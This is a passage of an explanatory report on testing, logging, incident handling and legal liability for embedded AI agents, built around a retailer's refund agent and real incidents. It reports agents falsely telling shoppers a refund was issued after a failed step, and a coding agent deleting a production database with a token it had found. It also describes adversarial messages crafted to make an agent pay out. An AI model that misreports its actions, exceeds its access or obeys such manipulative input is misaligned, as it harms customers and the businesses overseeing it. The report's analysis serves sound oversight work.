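|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so a vendor could have shown a successful run of almost any of them. Retail was the easiest area, with Claude Opus 5 succeeding in 81% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in 82%. Not every failed attempt means a wrong refund, because an attempt also fails if the agent does nothing or leaves out a step. On average, in about 80% of failures the agent couldn't recover from a problem with a tool or a lookup, and sometimes it carried on as if the step had worked. The agent might then tell a shopper that a refund was on its way when it hadn't issued one.

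Claude Opus 5 was dependable on some tasks and poor on others, so testers would learn little about the difficult ones by repeating one easy request many times. It passed all 20 attempts on 47.5% of the tasks and succeeded about 36% of the time on the rest. If it had had the same independent 66.5% chance of success on every attempt, it would have passed all 20 on only about 0.03% of the tasks.

Small differences between requests can also affect whether an agent succeeds. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on ServiceNow tasks, using ten versions of each task type that differed only in their records and values. Depending on which of four models it used, an agent that worked through predefined tools completed at least one version of 33% to 55% of the task types. It didn't complete all ten versions of any type with any of the models.

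Both studies used invented tasks, and newer models will probably do better. A vendor can also check each refund with ordinary code, which may make a product more reliable than the model it uses. But the retailer needs evidence of that from its own requests.

### Working out how many trials to run

Suppose the vendor announces a new model and the retailer tests the agent before accepting it. The retailer picks 300 past requests at random, removes personal details, and has staff write down the right decision for each. It then runs the agent once on each request in a test copy of the help desk, where no money moves. The agent makes no wrong refunds.

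The true error rate could still be above zero. If the agent wrongly refunds a share *p* of requests, the chance of 300 independent trials without a wrong refund is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

That is about 1%, or 50 wrong refunds a month at 5,000 requests, which would cost $4,000 at the average refund. For tests with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation.

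| Trials | Wrong refunds found | Highest plausible rate | Wrong refunds a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3% | 148 |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 50 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 79 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.26% | 13 |

The computing for such tests needn't cost much. Microsoft charges $0.05 for each agent action on Copilot Studio, according to Redress Compliance, another licensing consultancy. At that price, 300 trials of six actions each would cost $90, and 3,000 would cost $900. Staff time matters more, because deciding the right answers at two minutes per request would take 10 hours for 300 requests and 100 hours for 3,000. The retailer could reuse most of those answers until its refund policy changed.

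The trials have to be independent. Running 30 requests ten times each gives 300 results but covers only 30 situations, and the studies above suggest that an agent may fail consistently on a situation the retailer left out. Repeated runs can still show whether the agent decides the same request differently on different days.

The retailer should also set its pass mark before seeing the results, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends. Otherwise, a manager who wants the new version may decide afterwards that two wrong refunds are acceptable. The paper also advises against combining different measures into one score, since a good result on speed could hide a bad one on refunds.

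Results from several tests can be added together only while the agent stays the same. Ten tests of 300 different requests each, with no failures, would support the 0.1% limit, but an update after the fifth test would restart the count. If the vendor changes its product every week, the retailer may never reach 3,000 trials on one version unless it automates the test.

A smaller weekly test can still catch serious faults, including those caused by changes the vendor didn't announce. If an update raised the rate of wrong refunds to 5%, 50 trials would have a 92% chance of finding at least one. At a rate of 1%, the chance would be only 39%. The retailer could run 50 trials every week and 300 after each announced change to the model, prompt or tools.

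### What the test misses

The retailer needs to count wrong refusals separately from wrong refunds, because an agent that refused every request would make no wrong refunds in 3,000 trials. The sample needs enough valid requests to make the count of wrong refusals meaningful.

An overall rate can also hide unfair treatment of a small group. To check whether the agent treats shoppers with foreign surnames worse, the retailer could send identical requests under different names and compare the decisions. Requests from March may not represent those in December, when more shoppers return gifts they didn't buy themselves.

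Hostile input is the largest gap in the calculation, which holds only if future requests resemble the sample. A fraudster looks for an unusual message that makes the agent pay, and can then reuse it or share it with others. The agent could pass 3,000 ordinary trials and still pay every time it received that message.

The vendor should have specialists search for such messages after important changes. If they find none, the retailer still can't calculate an error rate from that result, because it doesn't know how hard the next attacker will try. It therefore needs the caps even after a clean test. With a daily cap of $20,000, an attacker who found a working message on Friday evening could take at most that amount before midnight, however many times they sent it.

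## Keeping records and handling incidents

If the refund agent pays out $20,000 on a Friday evening, the retailer has to work out on Monday which refunds were wrong, what caused them and whom to tell. Most of the evidence is in the vendor's systems, and the retailer can get only what the vendor recorded and chose to share. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, customers learned of a fault days or weeks after it began, and some questions about its extent remained unanswered.

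### What the log of one refund should contain

An audit log is a record of who or what did which action, when, and on whose authority. An agent's log has to be detailed enough for someone who wasn't there to reconstruct what happened. The entry for a single refund might look like this:

| Item | Entry | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02 on 3 March | Vendor. The retailer's accounts give the time of payment. |
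| Agent | Refund agent, under its own account | Vendor |
| Person it acted for | A shopper who had logged in and whose name matched the order | Vendor |
| Data read | The order, the shopper's photograph, the returns policy | Vendor |
| Tool calls | Looked up the order, then issued a refund of $80, which succeeded | Vendor. The retailer can confirm the payment. |
| Approval | None needed below $200 | Vendor |
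| Model and prompt | Model version 5, prompt hash beginning 7c1e | Vendor |
| Settings | Platform version 8.4, refund limit $200 | Vendor, and the retailer if its inventory is up to date |

The retailer can prove from its accounts that it paid $80, but not why. Without the list of data the agent read, it can't tell whether the agent misjudged the photograph or never opened it. Without the model version, it can't tell whether the mistakes began with an update. Asking the agent afterwards why it paid doesn't replace these records, because the model would write a new explanation instead of retrieving an old one.

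The vendor may also lack part of the record, because only the model developer would know if it had changed the hardware or software running version 5.

### What Microsoft's log contains

Some vendors already record much of this. Microsoft automatically logs each exchange with Copilot, including the user, the time, the application, the name and version of any agent, and the model's name, version and provider. For each file or email that Copilot used, it records the confidentiality label, whether Copilot read, created or modified the item, and whether the attempt succeeded. Microsoft also flags suspected prompt injection.

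The Copilot audit log lists prompts and replies only by an identification number, so an investigator has to find the text elsewhere. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes two sources for it, the compliance records in each user's mailbox and a programming interface for Copilot's history.

The common fields don't include human approvals or the system prompt. An investigator can partly reconstruct the settings from Microsoft's separate logs of administrators' changes to them. Those logs cover what the customer changed, but not necessarily what Microsoft changed on its own servers.

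Microsoft includes logs of its own AI products in the standard service. For other companies' AI applications, it charges per record and keeps each one for 180 days. A retailer using this service would be unable to look up a January refund if a shopper disputed it in August.

Records can also fail to reach the people who monitor them. Many companies copy their logs into a separate monitoring system, and SANS Institute's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026) warns that Copilot activity silently disappears from that copy if nobody has subscribed to a particular feed. The log in Microsoft's console could be complete while the security team sees no Copilot activity at all. A company can run a simple test by having an employee ask Copilot about a known file and checking whether the entry reaches the monitoring system.

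Keeping every record has drawbacks. The law firm Redgrave, cited by Office 365 for IT Pros, points out that an opponent in a lawsuit could demand every file Copilot opened, even briefly, while answering a question. The refund agent's log would also hold shoppers' complaints and photographs. The retailer could keep the tool calls, amounts and versions for the two years it asked for in its contract, and delete the photographs sooner.

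### Telling an agent from a person

A log is much less useful if the name in it could belong to either an employee or an agent. In Baron's survey, 68% of organisations couldn't tell the two apart very clearly. The Cloud Security Alliance ran the survey in January 2026 and received 228 responses from IT and security professionals.

That 68% is easy to overstate because it includes everyone who chose a weaker answer than "very clearly", and the report's summary omits the word "very". In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever started them, though only 25% agreed strongly. Many respondents can probably work out who did what with some effort.

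Aembit, the access-management company that commissioned the survey, helped write the questions, and the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The margin of error would be about six percentage points if the respondents were a random sample, but people who answer an online survey about agent identity may well be unusually worried about it or unusually well prepared.

A March 2026 incident at GitHub shows how the confusion can arise. After Copilot made a small correction in a programmer's pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues review before accepting, he noticed a recommendation there for another company's application. According to Techzine's *GitHub removes Copilot messages from pull requests*, the recommendation appeared as part of the programmer's own contribution. TechSpot reported that a search found nearly identical messages in more than 11,000 pull requests. The programmer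 said he hadn't known that Copilot could edit other people's text.

According to Windows Latest (2026), GitHub blamed a "programming logic issue" for making tips from its coding agent appear in the wrong place, and stopped adding them to pull requests. The harm was small because the messages were only advertising, but a reviewer would have attributed them to the wrong author. If the refund agent could write notes in the same way, the note "photograph checked, refund due" might appear under the name of an employee who had never seen the request.

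### Entries that never reached the log

In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security-training company Pistachio, found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log recording that it had opened the file. Whether the entry appeared depended on how the user worded the request. Korman noticed the missing entries by chance while testing a product that relied on the log, so ordinary users could have caused the same gaps by accident, and a dishonest employee could have caused them deliberately.

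Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives his account of what followed:

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Korman finds the problem and reports it to Microsoft |
| 10 July | He notices that Copilot's behaviour has changed, though Microsoft's tracker still says it is reproducing the fault |
| 2 August | Microsoft tells him a full fix will be out on 17 August and that he may publish from 18 August |
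| 14 August | Microsoft says it doesn't plan to tell customers |
| 19 August | Korman publishes |

Another security researcher, Michael Bargury of Zenity, had found and disclosed the problem about a year earlier. After Korman's article, Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the test and found the file correctly listed in the log.

Microsoft also declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier that companies use to track security flaws. It told Korman that it issues CVEs when customers have to act to protect themselves, and that it would install this fix for them. It had rated the flaw "important" but not "critical".

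That reasoning works for preventing further gaps, but installing the fix doesn't restore the missing entries. A hospital investigating who had opened a patient's file in June 2025 could have found no Copilot entry and cleared the employee. It needed to know that a missing entry proved nothing for that period, and only Microsoft could have told all its customers. Korman's employer sells security products and gains from the publicity, but the independent test supports his account of the fix, and Microsoft's reasons for silence are weak even if its premises are accepted.

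### The Copilot email fault

In the next case, the limit that failed was one customers had set. Microsoft 365 customers can label an email "Confidential" and write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from using anything with that label. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails anyway if they were in a user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324.

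| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Customers first report the fault |
| 3 February | Microsoft posts a service alert, identifies a "code issue" and begins deploying a fix |
| 10 February | Microsoft says the fix is rolling out |
| Mid-February | BleepingComputer reports the fault, and wider press coverage follows |
| 18 February | Microsoft says it is contacting some of the affected users |
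| 19 February | Microsoft is still waiting for the fix to reach the remaining customers |

The dates come from Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) and from The Stack, which saw Microsoft's alerts. Microsoft found the cause and started the repair less than three hours after logging the fault, a shorter delay than the 13 days before it logged the fault.

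The alert was easy to miss. It said Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages" but did not make clear that a security rule had failed, and The Stack suggests this mild wording is why few people noticed it. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft also classed the alert as an advisory, which usually means a problem of limited scope. An administrator sorting alerts by severity would have had little reason to open it.

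Microsoft said that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This is plausible, because the users had written the affected emails themselves. But the customers' rule restricted what Copilot could process. A law firm that had promised to keep a client's documents out of AI systems would have broken that promise even if no person saw anything new.

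Customers couldn't establish several things from what Microsoft published:

- Whether the fault began on 21 January or customers only noticed it then. The Stack found Microsoft's dates unclear on this point.
- Whether the flaw had always existed or came with an update. Office 365 for IT Pros asked Microsoft to publish a report explaining this.
- How many organisations the fault affected.
- Whether any confidential material had travelled further inside an organisation, for example in a summary that an employee pasted into a message. Microsoft didn't answer The Stack's question about such leaks.

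A customer could have looked for some of the answers by searching its own audit log for labelled emails that Copilot had read, but it would have had to guess the starting date. The log's policy field would have been little help, because Microsoft fills it in when a policy blocks or restricts access. A policy that failed to act would probably have left the field empty, as if the customer had no policy.

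Customers could also have tested the rule themselves. The Office 365 for IT Pros article reports a test that involved sending a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asking Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but couldn't disclose the contents. This test took place after the fix had arrived, but a customer running it every week in January would have found the fault within days. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, recommends testing whether Copilot respects labels instead of assuming it does.

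### Salesloft Drift and the chain of notice

Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its vendor, Salesloft, connected it to customers' Salesforce systems using tokens, digital keys that let one program into another without a password. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. In August the intruders used the tokens to copy data from Drift customers' Salesforce systems. Google said more than 700 companies might have been attacked, according to The Record's *Cloudflare, Zscaler among companies impacted by Salesloft Drift incident*.

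The thieves needed only the Drift chatbot's access credentials, and the chatbot did not malfunction. A company could therefore have tested every answer it gave and still lost its data.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was among the victims. It used Salesforce to handle support requests, so the stolen data included messages from Cloudflare's own customers, who may never have heard of Salesloft. Notice had to pass through several companies to reach them:

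| Date (2025) | Who gave notice | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft, after it cut Drift's connections to Salesforce | Anyone who read its website |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft | Cloudflare |
| 28 August | Google, which found that other connections were also affected | All Drift customers |
| 2 September | Cloudflare | Its affected customers |

The thieves copied Cloudflare's support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes, and Cloudflare's customers learned about it 16 days later. Cloudflare (2025) says that when Salesloft published its notice on 20 August, Cloudflare had no indication that the problem might concern its own systems. Salesloft had acted quickly to stop the theft, but it posted the notice on a website, where only customers who happened to look would see it.

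Cloudflare then took ten days to tell its own customers. During that time it searched the stolen text for passwords and keys, and found and replaced 104 of its own access tokens. This work made its notice more useful, but customers may also have pasted keys to other companies' services into their support requests, and Cloudflare couldn't replace those. A short warning on the first or second day, with details to follow, would have let customers start replacing those keys sooner.

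The case also shows how much a victim depends on records held elsewhere. The thieves deleted the job they had used to copy the data, and Cloudflare reconstructed the job from the remaining logs. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) told affected companies to open a support case with Salesforce to learn exactly which queries the thieves had run.

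### An agent that helped the wrong people

Meta's AI support agent, by contrast, took the wrong action itself. In March 2026 Meta began letting it reset passwords for people locked out of their accounts. The recovery process didn't properly check that the person asking owned the account, and attackers took over 20,225 Instagram accounts, according to Enterprise Security Tech. The attacks continued from 17 April until 31 May, when Meta discovered the flaw and disabled the tool. All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password. Here's What to Do* reports that hackers had been sharing the method in forums for weeks.

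Meta built the agent for its own service, so no customer company stood between it and the users. But a help-desk agent could fail in the same way. In a basic log, each bad reset would have looked like a successfully completed request. An investigator could have identified the bad resets only if the log recorded how the agent had checked who was asking. The refund agent's log should record this too, which is why the entry above records that the shopper had logged in and that the name matched the order.

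Companies that buy agents already worry about a similar failure. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* reports that Salesforce's customers have been reluctant to let agents take actions that involve money. The analyst Rebecca Wettemann said they fear an agent might refund a batch of transactions in the middle of the night.

### Responding in order

When a fault involves several companies, work can stall while each waits for another to act. The Coalition for Secure AI says this happens because nobody was assigned detection, containment and repair in advance. Baron's survey suggests that many companies haven't agreed on who is responsible even internally. Asked who is responsible when an agent does something unintended, 28% of respondents named security or IT, 25% named developers, 18% named the business side, and 15% didn't know.

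For the retailer, the assignments could be:

| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the agent | Shift supervisor | Switches it off, holds queued refunds and sends new requests to staff |
| 2. Save the evidence | IT administrator and vendor | The administrator exports the logs and settings. The vendor keeps the prompt, the model version and any logs it would normally delete. |
| 3. Report the fault | Head of customer service | Sends the vendor examples with times and order numbers |
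| 4. Warn others | Vendor | Tells the model developer and every customer whose agent may have the same fault |
| 5. Find the extent | Retailer and vendor | Establish the first and last affected request and list those in between |
| 6. Tell those affected | Retailer | Contacts shoppers, its insurer and any regulator that the law requires it to tell |
| 7. Correct the results | Retailer | Pays shoppers whom the agent wrongly refused |
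| 8. Find and repair the cause | Vendor, with the model developer | Explains in writing what failed and when it began |
| 9. Test the repair | Retailer | Runs the 300-request test again, adding the cases that failed |
| 10. Restart | Head of customer service | Approves the restart, at first with a lower refund limit |

The supervisor shouldn't have to wait for proof before stopping the agent. Stopping it for an afternoon takes up some of the retailer's staff time, but an agent that pays every request could spend $20,000 before reaching its daily cap.

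When an agent is embedded in a vendor's software, many of the usual ways to stop it depend on the vendor. In Baron's survey, 49% of organisations would disable the agent's identity, 49% would revoke its session tokens, and 42% would shut down the computers it runs on. The retailer can't shut down the vendor's computers, and it can do the other two only if the vendor gives it the controls. Someone also has to check what else the agent could reach. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted the storage that held the company's production database, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file.

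Preserving the evidence comes second because the vendor may destroy it by repairing the fault. A conscientious vendor might rewrite the prompt within three hours, but it should save the old version first. Otherwise nobody can rerun the failed requests under the same conditions.

The vendor should warn customers before it knows the cause. If it fears alarming them over something that may turn out to be minor, it can say what it doesn't yet know and send a second notice later. The first notice needs only the symptom, the earliest date the problem is known to have occurred, and what the customer can do now. A 48-hour notice clause in the contract would require this early warning, but only for faults the vendor has discovered.

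GitHub gave a useful example of the second kind of notice in August 2026, over a much smaller matter. A code-checking product it had released on 20 July automatically requested a Copilot review of every proposed change, and customers objected that this should have been their choice. GitHub (2026) announced the reversal and listed the rule it had created, the date the rule began and each setting it had turned off, so administrators could check the result without opening a support case.

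### Twenty-eight days of wrong refunds

At least some customers had known about the Copilot email fault for 28 days when Microsoft said it was contacting affected users. If the refund agent had a fault for as long, it would handle about 4,700 requests in that time (5,000 × 28 ÷ 30). Wrongly paying 3% of them would cost about $11,200 (140 refunds at the average of $80).

The retailer could easily miss this. Five wrong refunds a day add $400 to a daily total that can reach $13,000, so the cap would never stop the agent, and shoppers who receive money they weren't due rarely complain. At a 3% error rate, the weekly test of 50 requests has a 78% chance of finding at least one wrong refund the first time and a 95% chance within two weeks. If the retailer caught the fault after one week, the agent would have issued about 35 wrong refunds instead of 140.

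Once it knows about the fault, the retailer has to find the 140. Checking all 4,700 requests at two minutes each would take about 156 hours, a month's work for one person. It could first check a random sample of 300, which would take 10 hours. If nine of those were wrong, the true total would probably be between about 65 and 260. That range is narrow enough to decide how urgent the problem is, but the sample wouldn't identify the rest of the 140.

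A detailed log makes the search much shorter. Suppose the vendor's records show that the fault affected only requests about late delivery, which made up a tenth of the total. Staff would then need 16 hours to check about 470 requests. If the log also showed that the errors began when the vendor changed the prompt halfway through the period, the work would take a single day.

The retailer might decide not to ask shoppers to return $80 each, but it still owes money to the people the agent wrongly refused. Those cases are harder to find because a refusal leaves no payment in the retailer's accounts. Unless a shopper complains, the only record is in the vendor's log.

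## Who is legally liable for what the agent does

If the refund agent wrongly refuses a shopper, the shopper will usually claim the money from the retailer, which may then try to recover its costs from the vendor. The shopper can rely on consumer law, discrimination law and other protections that a contract between the two companies can't remove. The retailer depends mainly on that contract, including its liability cap and indemnities. The vendor may therefore end up bearing the loss even though the shopper claimed from the retailer, but if the shopper never claims, the shopper bears it.

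### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's reply, customers could apply for the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but the reply linked to a page of the same website that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and the airline refused the discount. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

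Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another.

The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a stronger defense. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, and the tribunal assumed that such evidence wouldn't have helped the airline. A retailer without its vendor's logs could face the same assumption, unless a tribunal accepted that the vendor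 had refused to hand them over.

*Moffatt* was decided by a tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today points out, and no other tribunal has to follow it. No vendor took part, so the tribunal didn't consider whether Air Canada could recover the money from whoever built the chatbot. The case also involved a chatbot that only gave information. If an agent refuses a shopper a refund, the shopper hasn't relied on a false statement and would normally sue for breach of the sales contract instead.

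### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells HR software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software from 2017 onwards and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 am, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

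Workday answered that it was a software vendor and that the federal discrimination laws didn't cover it. Those laws apply to employers, but they define an employer to include "any agent" of one. In this legal sense, an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf, whether or not it uses AI. The federal agency that enforces these laws took Mobley's side in its *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024).

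Judge Rita Lin accepted the theory in July 2024. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a vendor can be liable as an agent when employers delegate to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and discard everyone over 40, in which case the spreadsheet would play no part in deciding whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's software did play a part by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

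Lin also tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it don't know it does this. The employers wouldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, because they didn't intend to discriminate. If the law didn't cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for it.

The order was only a partial win for Mobley. Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because he hadn't alleged facts showing that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. The case went ahead on disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so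 Lin made no finding about how the software behaves. She also didn't excuse the employers, who remain liable for hiring decisions they delegate.

In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants to join the age claim by opting in to a collective action. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and hadn't received its recommendation. Workday objected that each customer could turn its AI features on or off and could ignore the results. Lin replied that the central question, whether the system disadvantages older applicants, was the same for all the applicants. The test for preliminary certification was lenient, and the order's only direct effect was that applicants would be notified of the case. Workday could ask her to break up the collective once both sides had gathered evidence.

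Workday next disputed whether the case covered HiredScore, technology it gained by buying another company after Mobley first sued. It argued that HiredScore was a separate product on a separate platform. In July 2025 Lin nevertheless included applicants whom HiredScore's AI features had scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and ordered Workday to identify the customers that had enabled those features, according to HR Dive. Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025) quotes her reasoning that Workday's changes to its features didn't put the newer ones outside the claim. She put off considering any important differences between the products. Vendors of embedded agents therefore can't assume that a feature is safe from an existing lawsuit because it arrived in an update, and they may have to give their opponents a list of the customers that enabled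 it.

Workday has since lost most of the preliminary arguments:

- In January 2026 it argued that federal age law doesn't let job applicants, as opposed to employees, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had agreed with that view, but Lin did not, as HR Dive reported. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summed up the order of 6 March as "not much, carry on".
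- On 22 June Lin let claims under California's own discrimination law proceed. Workday had argued that its liability should depend on whether its customers were liable. She held that a vendor acting for an employer answers directly for its own conduct, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*.
- In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

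Workday did win one ruling, reported by Law360 on 1 June, that attorney-client privilege protected its bias-testing data, so the applicants couldn't see it. A vendor can have good reasons to test with its lawyers, who need frank results to advise it. But a customer that asks for the same tests may be told they are confidential, so it should ask for a separate set that the vendor is willing to share.

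In September, the applicants also asked to bring class actions, which would include people without requiring them to opt in. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's two responses of 10 November. In one, Workday opposes the classes, which it says could include millions of people. In the other, it asks Judge Lin to break up the age discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those who joined, and that two different companies built the three disputed features.

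Workday also points out that the applicants who gave statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. That doesn't rule out bias, because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, and a biased tool could simply make those outcomes more common for older applicants. A proper comparison would need rejection rates by age, and Workday says the data the applicants obtained doesn't include ages. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

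The agency theory may not extend far beyond hiring, because it rests on statutes that define an employer to include its agents. The law on refunds has no such definition. The spreadsheet test is still a useful rough guide elsewhere. The more decisions a product makes on its own, the harder it is for the vendor to argue that it only supplied a tool.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a company that is sued over an AI system it developed, modified or used can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the refund example, this applies to the model developer, the vendor and the retailer.

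The law doesn't create a new right to sue, and it doesn't make companies liable for everything their AI does. A claimant still has to prove the ordinary elements of a claim. Defendants can argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was at fault. The retailer couldn't argue that the agent decided by itself, but it could argue that the vendor had changed the model without warning.

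The foreseeability argument could leave a large gap in liability. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites legal research suggesting that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. A defendant could try to revive the autonomy defence by arguing that no reasonable company would have predicted the agent's decision. A court could answer that the company only needed to foresee that the agent would sometimes refuse valid requests, which any retailer can foresee. Whether courts ask if the company could foresee the specific decision or only the general kind of error will probably matter more than the ban on the autonomy defence.

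### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. Lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product under the 1985 directive. The new one explicitly includes software, whether the customer installs it or uses it online, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

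Its rules on updates suit embedded agents well. A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, including an update, that is still within its control. A help-desk vendor runs the platform on its own servers, so it clearly controls the updates. If the vendor builds another firm's defective model into the product, the model developer can also be liable, as the maker of a component.

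Only people can claim, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Damage | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a person's belongings | Yes, unless they use them only for work |
| Private photographs that an agent deletes | Yes |
| The retailer's order database | No, because it is professional data and the retailer is a company |
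| A wrongly refused refund | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Discrimination | Not by itself |

Most mistakes by office, customer-service and HR agents therefore fall outside the directive. The directive would apply if a support agent advised a shopper to keep using a faulty heater and the heater started a fire. The shopper would still have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

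The directive makes that easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the point to be presumed is likely. The vendor can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person.

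Member states have until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and has to use the existing national law until the new law takes effect. National laws will still differ somewhat afterwards, because states may decide whether manufacturers are liable for risks that science couldn't have detected at the time.

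It is less clear which rules apply to a help desk that a retailer subscribed to in 2024. The directive's introductory text treats a product as newly placed on the market when it is substantially modified, including by a software update. Adding an agent that can spend money might qualify, while fixing a button wouldn't. A vendor that adds an agent in January 2027 should expect claimants to argue that the new rules apply.

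### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. For an embedded agent, the vendor is normally the provider and the customer is the deployer. The model developer has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that the industry commonly uses these terms differently, with "deployer" often meaning the company that adapts a model for others. A contract that uses the word should therefore define it.

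The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The provider must assess and document the system before selling it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance, and keep its logs. Most of these are duties to take care. According to the paper, the deployer guarantees that monitoring exists, but not that harm will be avoided. The duty to suspend a system is stricter under the paper's interpretation, because the deployer must stop using the system once there is reason to think it may present a risk.

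A customer takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

The last is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose the retailer's store managers notice that the help-desk agent sorts messages well and have it rank applications for Christmas jobs. The vendor sold the agent for customer service, so the retailer becomes the provider of a high-risk hiring system that it didn't build and can't document. The vendor then has to help by giving the retailer information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. If the vendor adds a ranking feature in an update, the vendor is the provider and the retailer stays a deployer.

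The EU has postponed these high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). An employer whose HR vendor turns on a ranking agent in early 2027 will have months to prepare for these duties, but discrimination and data protection law already apply to the employer.

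Breaking the AI Act can lead to fines, but the Act gives affected people no compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make compensation claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Controller and processor

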